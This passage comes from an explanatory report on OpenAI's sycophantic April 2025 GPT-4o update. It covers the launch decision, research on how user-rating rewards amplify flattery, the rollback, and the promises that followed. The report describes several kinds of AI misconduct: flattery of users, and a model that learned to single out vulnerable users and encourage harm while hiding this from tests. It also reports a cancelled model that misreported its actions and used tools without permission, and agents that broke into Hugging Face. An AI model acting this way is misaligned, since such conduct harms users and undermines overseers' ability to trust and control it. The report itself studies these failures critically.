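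He also objected to how OpenAI had handled its testers' concerns. He argued that when experienced reviewers think a model is off, the company must at least find out why before deciding to launch, and should not launch if it can't. He was "pretty stunned" that such concerns had not already been able to block a release. He did not think adding a test for sycophancy was enough, because he thought OpenAI habitually tested for particular faults it had thought of and would be surprised by the next one. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that anyone understood all the ways in which training on thumbs-up data could go wrong. If he is right, continuing to use that data means accepting a risk that nobody can yet measure.

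However, Mowshowitz himself thought failures such as flattery made the models less useful, which gave companies a strong commercial reason to fix them in the short to medium term. The ridicule that HH received supports this view.

### What OpenAI's internal records could settle

The brief for Georgetown Law came out on 30 July 2025, nearly four months before the Times investigation. Erie Meyer, Stephanie Nguyen, Laura Edelson and Jonathan Mayer had held senior technology posts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, and they wrote it partly for policymakers and enforcers. They describe the launch alongside earlier events, including OpenAI's closure of a safety team in May 2024 and a Financial Times report in April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. These events make a hurried launch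 more plausible, but the brief contains no evidence that OpenAI shortened the checks on this update.

Their open questions fell into six groups. They asked:

- what OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy before 25 April, and what its messages and research showed about that knowledge;
- how it approved the update, and who was accountable for the release;
- which safety measures it used, how the update scored on them compared with earlier models, and what score it required;
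- what it changed in the model, the training data and its safeguards after the rollback, and how it tested those changes;
- which reports from testers, researchers or users had documented sycophantic behaviour, and what it did in response;
- how it told users that they had received answers of a kind it now considered a safety concern.

The Times later partly answered what OpenAI had known beforehand and what its testers had reported, but not who was accountable. The last question had received little attention elsewhere. OpenAI published its posts on its website, where someone who had acted on the model's advice that weekend might never see them.

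The four technologists also argued that nobody without access to the company could tell whether it had put its corrective measures into practice. Outsiders can question ChatGPT and score its answers for flattery, and the brief linked to public datasets for doing so. But if a later model flattered less, they could not tell whether testers had gained the power to stop a launch or managers had been luckier with the next candidate. Outsiders can more easily investigate faults in the restored version, GG, which Altman had included among the models he called sycophantic, than the decision to release HH.

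A fairly small set of documents would resolve most of the dispute over that decision:

- The Slack channel would show when staff created it, whether they were discussing HH, and which managers could read it. A message calling HH sycophantic before 25 April would make OpenAI's "wasn't explicitly flagged" very hard to defend.
- The testers' original notes would show whether they described a vague oddity or the specific behaviour that users later complained about.
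- The A/B results for every finalist would show how much HH raised return rates, and whether OpenAI passed over a less flattering version that had scored as well on everything else.
- The launch approval and the material prepared for it would show who decided, whether the testers' concerns reached them, and how prominently usage figures featured.
- Staff targets for spring 2025 would show whether anyone involved stood to gain from a rise in daily users.
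- Drafts of the second post would show whether its writers knew about the Slack channel and the return rates when they chose their words.

OpenAI's account would look substantially right if return rates were a minor part of the approval and the Slack messages came after the launch, while the critics' would if the approval led with return rates and its readers had seen the team's objections. Investigators have since asked for records of this kind. Bernama (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI in June for documents on subjects including user retention and model sycophancy. In a lawsuit covered by PBS, Florida alleges that the company ignored internal safety warnings.

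## Whether the training explanation holds up

OpenAI says that several changes together weakened the signal restraining sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made matters worse. It published no figures for checking this in GPT-4o, but outsiders can ask whether training behaves this way in general. The explanation holds only if people's ratings sometimes favour flattery, training turns that preference into behaviour, and changes that pass their tests separately can fail in combination.

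### How two changes can pass alone and fail together

Suppose that training gives each answer a total reward

R = (1 − w)·P + w·U

where P is the main score, U is a score for how much users like the answer, and w is the share of the total that depends on U. OpenAI uses more signals than this and has not said how it combines them, so the formula is only a sketch.

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer has a P of 0.8 and a U of 0.4, while a flattering one has a P of 0.5 and a U of 0.9. The developer is considering two changes. One makes user ratings count for 30 per cent of the total (w = 0.3). The other doesn't involve ratings but happens to raise the flattering answer's P to 0.6, perhaps because new training data makes flattery sound better informed.

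| Changes made | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User ratings count for 30 per cent | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Flattering answer's P rises to 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both changes the flattering answer scores higher by 0.01. A team that tested each change separately and checked only which answer scored higher would approve both, and then train a model towards flattery.

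The two changes can together eliminate the candid answer's lead without any unusual interaction. That lead starts at 0.30. The ratings alone cut it by 0.24 and the other change alone cuts it by 0.10, so the candid answer stays ahead in both cases. Together they cut it by 0.31, which is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects but enough to put the candid answer behind.

Under the formula, the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds a threshold: the candid answer's lead on P divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on U. Before the second change, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375, so a weight of 0.3 is safe. Afterwards it is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, and the same weight is too high. A developer can therefore make an existing weight unsafe by changing other parts of the training.

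### Whether people's ratings favour flattery

Well before April 2025, researchers had evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful of two. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowd-workers also favoured truthful answers.

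Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, also tested the preference model behind the company's Claude 2. A preference model, or reward model, learns from people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then uses its predictions as scores. The researchers wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The model scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Human judges also preferred the explanatory correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

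More recent work suggests the preference is weaker and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), distinguishes warranted agreement with a user's claim from unwarranted agreement. It calculates how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three datasets of human choices. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

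The datasets disagreed sharply on the most relevant cases, in which a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts. So users may prefer flattery only weakly on average but strongly in the personal conversations that OpenAI later admitted it had not made a primary focus.

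ChatGPT users rate replies to their own prompts, which probably matters. The human judges in the misconceptions test did not hold the false beliefs and had no stake in them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that bias will be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, since people who share a misconception tend to prefer answers that repeat it, but they did not test this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are a riskier source of rewards than the paid judgements used in most of the older research.

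### How training turns a preference into behaviour

Biased ratings produce a biased model only under certain conditions, which Shapira and colleagues worked out for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that raises rewards while keeping the model close to its starting behaviour. In that setting, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βR), where R is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When β is small, sycophancy rises if the starting model's agreeable answers get higher rewards on average than its corrections. When β is large, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if corrections get higher rewards on average.

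Their formula also gives how often the model would flatter, which the table above doesn't show. Suppose the starting model gives the candid and the flattering answer equally often, and β is 10, another invented figure. With neither change, training cuts flattery to about 5 per cent of answers. The share is 12 per cent if only the flattering answer's P is raised, 35 per cent if only the user ratings are added, and 52 per cent with both. The candid answer still "wins" when the developer adds only the ratings, but users would see about seven times as much flattery as without them.

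OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually, but the invented changes cast some doubt on how reassuring that was. If the real changes behaved at all like the invented ones, a test that counted flattering answers would have shown a problem before anyone combined them. Without such a test, OpenAI could judge a change beneficial even if that change used up most of the margin.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief or an objection to a right answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts and favoured correction on the rest.

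To see whether those scores predicted behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the mathematics assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no company has.

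Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the invented example with both changes, that penalty is only 0.01, but it would return flattery to the starting level of 50 per cent of answers, not to the 5 per cent that training on P alone had achieved. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, including agreement that a model expresses by what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction.

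A cruder version had already worked in a small experiment. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted the classifier's score from the reward. They asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user liked the poem and sometimes that the user disliked it, and measured how much this changed the tone of the comments. Selecting answers with an unmodified reward model, UltraRM, made the chatbot more sycophantic, and selecting with the penalty made it less so.

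Papadatos and Freedman got the opposite result with another reward model, Starling-RM. Sycophancy fell clearly as they selected more strongly on its unmodified scores, which they noted contradicts Sharma and colleagues. They suggested that Starling-RM may have avoided some human bias because it was trained only on AI-generated preferences, or that it may have been too small to learn to favour flattery. The test used only 100 poems, but it is a counterexample to the idea that optimising for preferences always increases sycophancy.

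Sharma and colleagues' results were also mixed. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's preference model reduced a chatbot's tendency to repeat users' mistakes, but that tendency grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Starling shows a similar split, since the chatbot its developers trained against Starling-RM with reinforcement learning was slightly more sycophantic than the one they started from. The effect of a reward signal seems to depend on the model, the prompts and the training method as well as the signal, so knowing that OpenAI used thumbs ratings isn't enough to infer how they affected GPT-4o.

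### The closest published parallel

The best evidence about user ratings in a working product comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would put a heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, on an answer. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), changing only the weight on predicted Love reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

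As that weight rose, helpfulness, which a separate reward model judged from expert annotators' preferences, fell by 4 per cent in the middle version and 16 per cent in the one with the highest weight. Safety scores fell too. Han and colleagues explained that effort spent on raising one reward leaves less for the others, much as OpenAI says its new signals weakened the primary one. Adding a competing reward was enough to lower these scores, even though Meta had not reduced the weights on helpfulness or safety.

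In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent for the middle version and 28 per cent for the most heavily weighted one. The answers had become noticeably more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so the most heavily weighted version began saying goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.72 per cent for the version trained without Love reactions.

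In Meta's experiment, giving modest weight to user approval made a large commercial chatbot more popular but reduced its independently measured quality. OpenAI says much the same happened with GPT-4o. However, Meta did not measure sycophancy, and a heart means something different from a thumbs-up.

### Other possible sources of the flattery

Other researchers doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after learning from sample answers were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after the later preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, agreement with users'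 opinions rose most in a still later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by distinguishing deference to a claim in the question from abandoning a stated answer when the user merely objects. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models and measured both how firmly each model held its answer and how far a user's claim moved it. Every model showed some of the first habit even before any training as an assistant, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second habit was largely absent at that point and appeared only in the later stages. Researchers will therefore tend to trace sycophancy to the early stages if they measure the first habit and to the later stages if they measure the second.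 Neither habit is quite the same as the effusive praise that made the April update notorious.

These findings weaken OpenAI's account less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues asked where sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain why it rose sharply between two versions of GPT-4o released a month apart. A model can learn to flatter from its sample answers and then flatter far more when a new reward encourages it. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, training has little to amplify unless the starting model already sometimes agrees with users when they are wrong. The open models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained on curated preference data instead of live users' ratings. Some of their sample answers came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so part of the effect could have come from that earlier training.

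But Yang and colleagues do give a reason to look harder at another change OpenAI listed, "fresher data." OpenAI didn't say what the data were or at which stage it used them. If they included new sample answers, training on those answers could have made the model more flattering before any reward signal was applied. Yang and colleagues also point out that blaming human preferences shifts attention away from developers, who choose the data. The same is true of blaming thumbs ratings, since users supply them but OpenAI decided how much they should count.

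The primary reward signal may itself have had a weakness. Developers increasingly have one language model grade another's answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated such criteria for 20 admirable values, including supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model on each set. Some of the criteria rewarded flattery. For example, those for social harmony favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models whose criteria emphasised a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for models whose criteria favoured its opposite.

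The gap is small, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Still, a grader that scores validation as kindness would raise a flattering answer's main score, as the second change in the worked example does. OpenAI has not said what its primary signal was, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restrained sycophancy strongly until other signals outweighed it, or only ever restrained it weakly.

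Memory may also have mattered more than OpenAI thought. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before a question written for that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI updated in April. Models showed a smaller increase when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The study provides some of the broad evidence OpenAI had said it lacked, but its synthetic profiles may be tidier and more revealing than what ChatGPT remembers about real people.

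### Why the A/B test was a weak check

OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the April update and to judge it in the A/B test. This can be very misleading, as in the worked example, where the test would in effect measure U. Making both changes raises the model's rate of flattery from 5 to 52 per cent and its average U from 0.42 to 0.66, while the main score, which the test does not measure, falls from 0.79 to 0.70. The fault would therefore appear as a large improvement, and a bigger trial would only make the company more confident in that result.

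Meta's results show this in practice. The version with the worst helpfulness score and the odd goodbyes clearly did best on Love reactions. Han and colleagues also found that, across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained directly for Love reactions, their reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in live Love reactions. They reasonably presented this as proof that the reward model predicts what users do. But it also means that a company that trains on such a score should mostly expect the matching live reaction to rise, so the rise adds little evidence that the answers are good.

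Usage figures are somewhat more independent, since people can return to a chatbot they never rate, but they still overlap with ratings. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a 10-point higher share of thumbs-up ratings went with 5 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives more direct evidence that flattery can raise both measures. In a live study, sycophantic answers increased participants' ratings of response quality by 0.38 and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51 on the study's scales, after adjusting for attitudes to AI, personality and other factors. Participants also trusted the chatbot more. But they became surer that they were in the right and less inclined to repair the relationship they were discussing, and these effects would not show up in thumbs-up ratings or return visits.

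Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a minority of users. Mowshowitz had warned that a model can please most people while badly harming a few, and an earlier experiment suggests that a model can learn through training to single out those few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports training a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one set of conversations, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist. Some of the simulated users were gullible or overdependent and gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

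This would be hard to detect in an A/B test. With 98 per cent of users getting normal answers, the average rating would hardly change, and if anything it would rise, because the users at risk gave good ratings. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem too. Their experiment used simulated users with deliberately obvious vulnerabilities, so it shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it does so in real products. GPT-4o's flattery in April was much less selective, which is why so many people noticed it.

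OpenAI could have made its A/B test more informative by adding a measure that did not depend on users' approval. For example, reviewers who did not know which version had written an answer could have checked a sample for unwarranted praise, with extra cases from conversations about health, relationships and beliefs. The company's expert testers were doing something similar informally, and their unease was the most independent evidence it had. A good A/B test result was a weak reason to overrule them, because flattery would also have produced a good result.

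### The experiment that would decide it

The published research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. People sometimes reward flattery, training can amplify that preference, and adding a new reward can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. Starling-RM and the open models show that none of this is inevitable. Outsiders don't know how the signals were weighted or how much each change contributed, so they cannot establish that this mechanism caused the sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues fairly cite OpenAI's account as consistent with their theory, but their paper does not confirm the account.

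Altman's complaint about more than one update, and the Wall Street Journal's report of earlier training on user preferences, also suggest that the new thumbs signal was not the only cause. OpenAI could test this by retraining the April model with one change removed at a time. Each run would start from the same earlier model. One would leave out the thumbs signal, another the memory changes, a third the fresher data, and further runs the changes OpenAI never named. OpenAI would then give every version the same sycophancy test, along with HH and the March version, GG. Repeating each run would show how much the results vary by chance.

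If flattery fell to GG's level only when OpenAI removed the thumbs signal, that signal would be the main cause. If flattery stayed high without the signal, the second post emphasized the wrong change. If removing any one of several changes fixed the problem, OpenAI would be right to blame the combination, and it would make little sense to ask what percentage each change contributed. In the worked example, either change tips the balance once the other is in place.

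A large company has the resources to run such an experiment. Meta ran a simpler version, varying only the weight on Love reactions, and each round of training took 256 high-end chips one or two days. If OpenAI kept the models from its separate tests of each change, it could measure their sycophancy without training new ones. Outsiders cannot do this because they have neither those models nor the data and reward signals needed to recreate them.

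## Whether the rollback and the promised changes solved the problem

OpenAI removed the model that users had complained about when it withdrew HH, whichever of the model's changes was to blame. But GG, the March version it restored, was also somewhat sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was among the updates Altman had called sycophantic. His complaint about "the last couple of" updates supports their report, since GG came just before HH. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

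OpenAI's second post described the restored model as "an earlier version of GPT‑4o with more balanced responses". That is fair if the comparison is with the withdrawn update, but the post did not mention that Altman had publicly criticised the restored version too, five days earlier. OpenAI published no sycophancy score for either version in its posts, so outsiders could not tell how much of the flattery the rollback removed.

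GPT-4o then remained the default for another 14 weeks, whereas HH had lasted about four days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters did not say which version each person used, and a collection of cases cannot show how common such harm was.

The cases suggest that HH was not the whole problem. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died on 11 April, two weeks before HH reached most users. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a different fault from flattery that withdrawing HH did not address.

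### GPT-4o's long exit

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Many objected. They found GPT-5 colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The protest shows why OpenAI could not settle the question of sycophancy by asking its users. A writer might prefer GPT-4o for good reasons, and a model can be warm without flattering people. But someone who misses the model's warmth may also miss being told that every idea is brilliant, and OpenAI cannot tell from a request to bring the model back whether the person wants the warmth, the flattery, or both.

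OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because newer models now offered what GPT-4o's admirers had asked for, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

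OpenAI did not mention sycophancy, a known fault of GPT-4o, in the retirement notice. It wrote that feedback from the model's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also promised to deal with "overly cautious or preachy responses". The company presented the retirement as the end of an old product whose best qualities it had carried forward.

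According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers set up for their own purposes. A version of GPT-4o therefore remained available to some ChatGPT users for just over eleven months after the rollback.

### Whether later models flatter less

GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests, which the company reported in the GPT-5 system card, a document describing the model's safety testing. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a sample of real replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

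A later outside study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same. It compared the two models on ChatGPT's website, where most people use them, and through the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. The researchers used 14 opening messages on topics such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and home-made physics. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. For the website tests, research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

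This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalating the drama, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. OpenAI's own sycophancy test showed a similar reduction of two-thirds, although the website's researchers were measuring more than sycophancy. Helpful behaviour improved only slightly. GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back, and its sycophancy score averaged nearly one per reply. A strong instance could count as three, so this average does not mean that nearly every reply contained flattery.

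GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better for someone who is becoming more delusional.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and their user artificial. The two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the individual behaviours), but the main results held with either grader. The researchers ran the tests in October 2025, months after the rollback, and did not test HH. Their results are the closest outside measurement of GPT-4o's behaviour after the rollback, but they cannot show how much the rollback improved it.

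Testing ChatGPT for flattery through the API could give badly wrong results in either direction, which should worry anyone who wants to check OpenAI from outside. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API than on the website. OpenAI offers these API versions so that developers can evaluate the models used in ChatGPT, and most researchers test through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate.

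Results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October API tests with mid-August tests by SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied their opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed, which suggests that the difference came from GPT-5 and not from the method.

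Kirgis and colleagues treat this as a reason for companies to be open about updates, but it does not show that OpenAI changed the model secretly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI announced an October update to help GPT-5 recognise distress and calm conversations, and that update may explain some or all of the reversal.

Two other outside groups found GPT-5 safer. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave advice suited to the condition. But it missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology team that had earlier worked with OpenAI to study ChatGPT use found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but still weak when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

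In a sample of conversations analysed after GPT-5's release, OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent. These figures do not measure how the model answered those users, and without a comparable figure from before GPT-5 they cannot show whether the new model helped. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that between 5 and 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

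For 2026 the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad answers about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance over a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. It was also more honest about its work. When OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a search tool and made the tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

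These tests overlap with sycophancy but don't replace a test for it. A model could avoid encouraging emotional reliance, report its work honestly, and still call a bad business plan genius. The card has no section on sycophancy in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, where a reader would expect one. OpenAI may still run such a test privately. Mowshowitz remarked in *GPT-5.6*, about the earlier card for that model, that OpenAI leaves out a lot that Anthropic includes.

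### The eleven promises, graded

OpenAI supplies nearly all the evidence about whether it kept the promises in its second post. In this table, "kept" means that public evidence supports the claim, not that anyone independent has confirmed it.

| Promise | Grade | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch | Impossible to check | Internal records only |
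| Treat behaviour problems as able to block a launch | Partly kept | OpenAI, through the press |
| Block launches on proxy or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good | Impossible to check | Internal records only |
| Add an opt-in alpha phase in some cases | Impossible to check | Internal records only |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Impossible to check | Internal records only |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept | OpenAI |
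| Make sycophancy evaluations part of deployment | Partly kept | OpenAI |
| Test more of the principles for model behaviour | Kept | OpenAI |
| Announce updates proactively, however subtle | Partly kept | OpenAI's notices and users' reactions |
| Explain the known limitations of incremental updates | Partly kept | OpenAI's notices |
| Make deeply personal advice a bigger part of safety work | Kept | OpenAI and outside researchers |

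The promise about personal advice has the best support, because outside researchers found that the model's behaviour had improved. OpenAI also began scanning conversations for mentions of suicide and self-harm, encouraging people to take breaks during long sessions, and offering alerts to parents.

OpenAI's tests have improved too. In April, the company relied on ratings and usage, which flattery could raise. It addressed this weakness by measuring sycophancy in GPT-5's A/B tests. Since then, it has added long simulated conversations and tests of whether models respect restrictions. It built some of the tests for GPT-6 Astra only after training had finished, so that the model could not have learned to pass them.

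The sycophancy promise gets a lower grade because the published evidence is uneven. OpenAI clearly tested GPT-5 for sycophancy before launch. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's card covered closely related problems in detail but gave no comparable figure for sycophancy, so readers could not tell whether it had continued to fall. OpenAI had promised only to run the tests, not to publish the results, so it may have kept the promise in full without outsiders being able to tell.

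OpenAI's communication has improved after a bad start. It removed GPT-4o without warning only three months after promising to tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models. In January 2026 it gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, another older model. The notes also cover small changes, such as the removal of canvas, an editing tool, from two versions of GPT-5.5.

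It is easier to tell people that a feature will disappear than to tell them how a model might mislead them. OpenAI has sometimes explained the drawbacks of a small update. In June 2025, for example, it warned that a change to ChatGPT's voice mode could occasionally reduce sound quality. But in April it had needed to warn people about the model's judgement. The canvas notice described what users were losing and what would replace it, but not how the models behaved.

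The promises that outsiders cannot check are mostly about how OpenAI makes decisions. A system card can include every test result without showing whether a tester who disliked the model could have stopped the launch. The promised alpha phase is hard to check for other reasons. OpenAI planned one only "in some cases", so no single launch without one would break the promise, and a small trial among volunteers might attract no public attention.

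Georgetown's technologists complained in July 2025 that outsiders could not verify the corrective measures, and outsiders still cannot verify the promises about internal decisions. Mowshowitz wanted the testers to have a veto. To tell whether they have anything like one, an outsider would need an example of OpenAI holding back a model that users liked but its experts disliked.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

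In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, in circumstances that partly fit that description. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model's reports to users about what it had or had not done were not always true. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

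GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, was better in other ways. It was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and persisting with it. OpenAI had faced a similar choice with HH, which scored better on something users wanted but was less honest with them, and had decided to launch it.

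The second post had said that problems with deception or reliability could block a launch, so the cancellation is consistent with OpenAI keeping that promise. It is the strongest public evidence that a behaviour problem can now stop a release. It is also stronger evidence than a new policy document would be, because OpenAI gave up a model it had been about to sell.

But the promise may not have been the reason. OpenAI had tightened its controls after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI presents new alignment evaluations, which could block a model from internal use, as part of its response to that incident and to the model's growing hacking ability. It does not connect them with the sycophancy episode. The break-in would have given OpenAI good reason to hold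 back an agent that exceeded its authority even if it had never written the second post.

OpenAI also had firmer evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra than it had against the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions. In its second post, OpenAI promised to stop a launch if tests went badly, and also if experts felt uneasy about a model that had passed its tests. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is evidence only that OpenAI will do the first, which is easier.

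The commercial pressures were also different. People who pay for an agent don't want it to use their accounts without permission or misreport what it did, so OpenAI had a business reason to withhold a model that did these things. Flattery, however, can make a model more popular. OpenAI may also have lost relatively little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Holding back HH in April 2025 would have meant giving up the version that users preferred.

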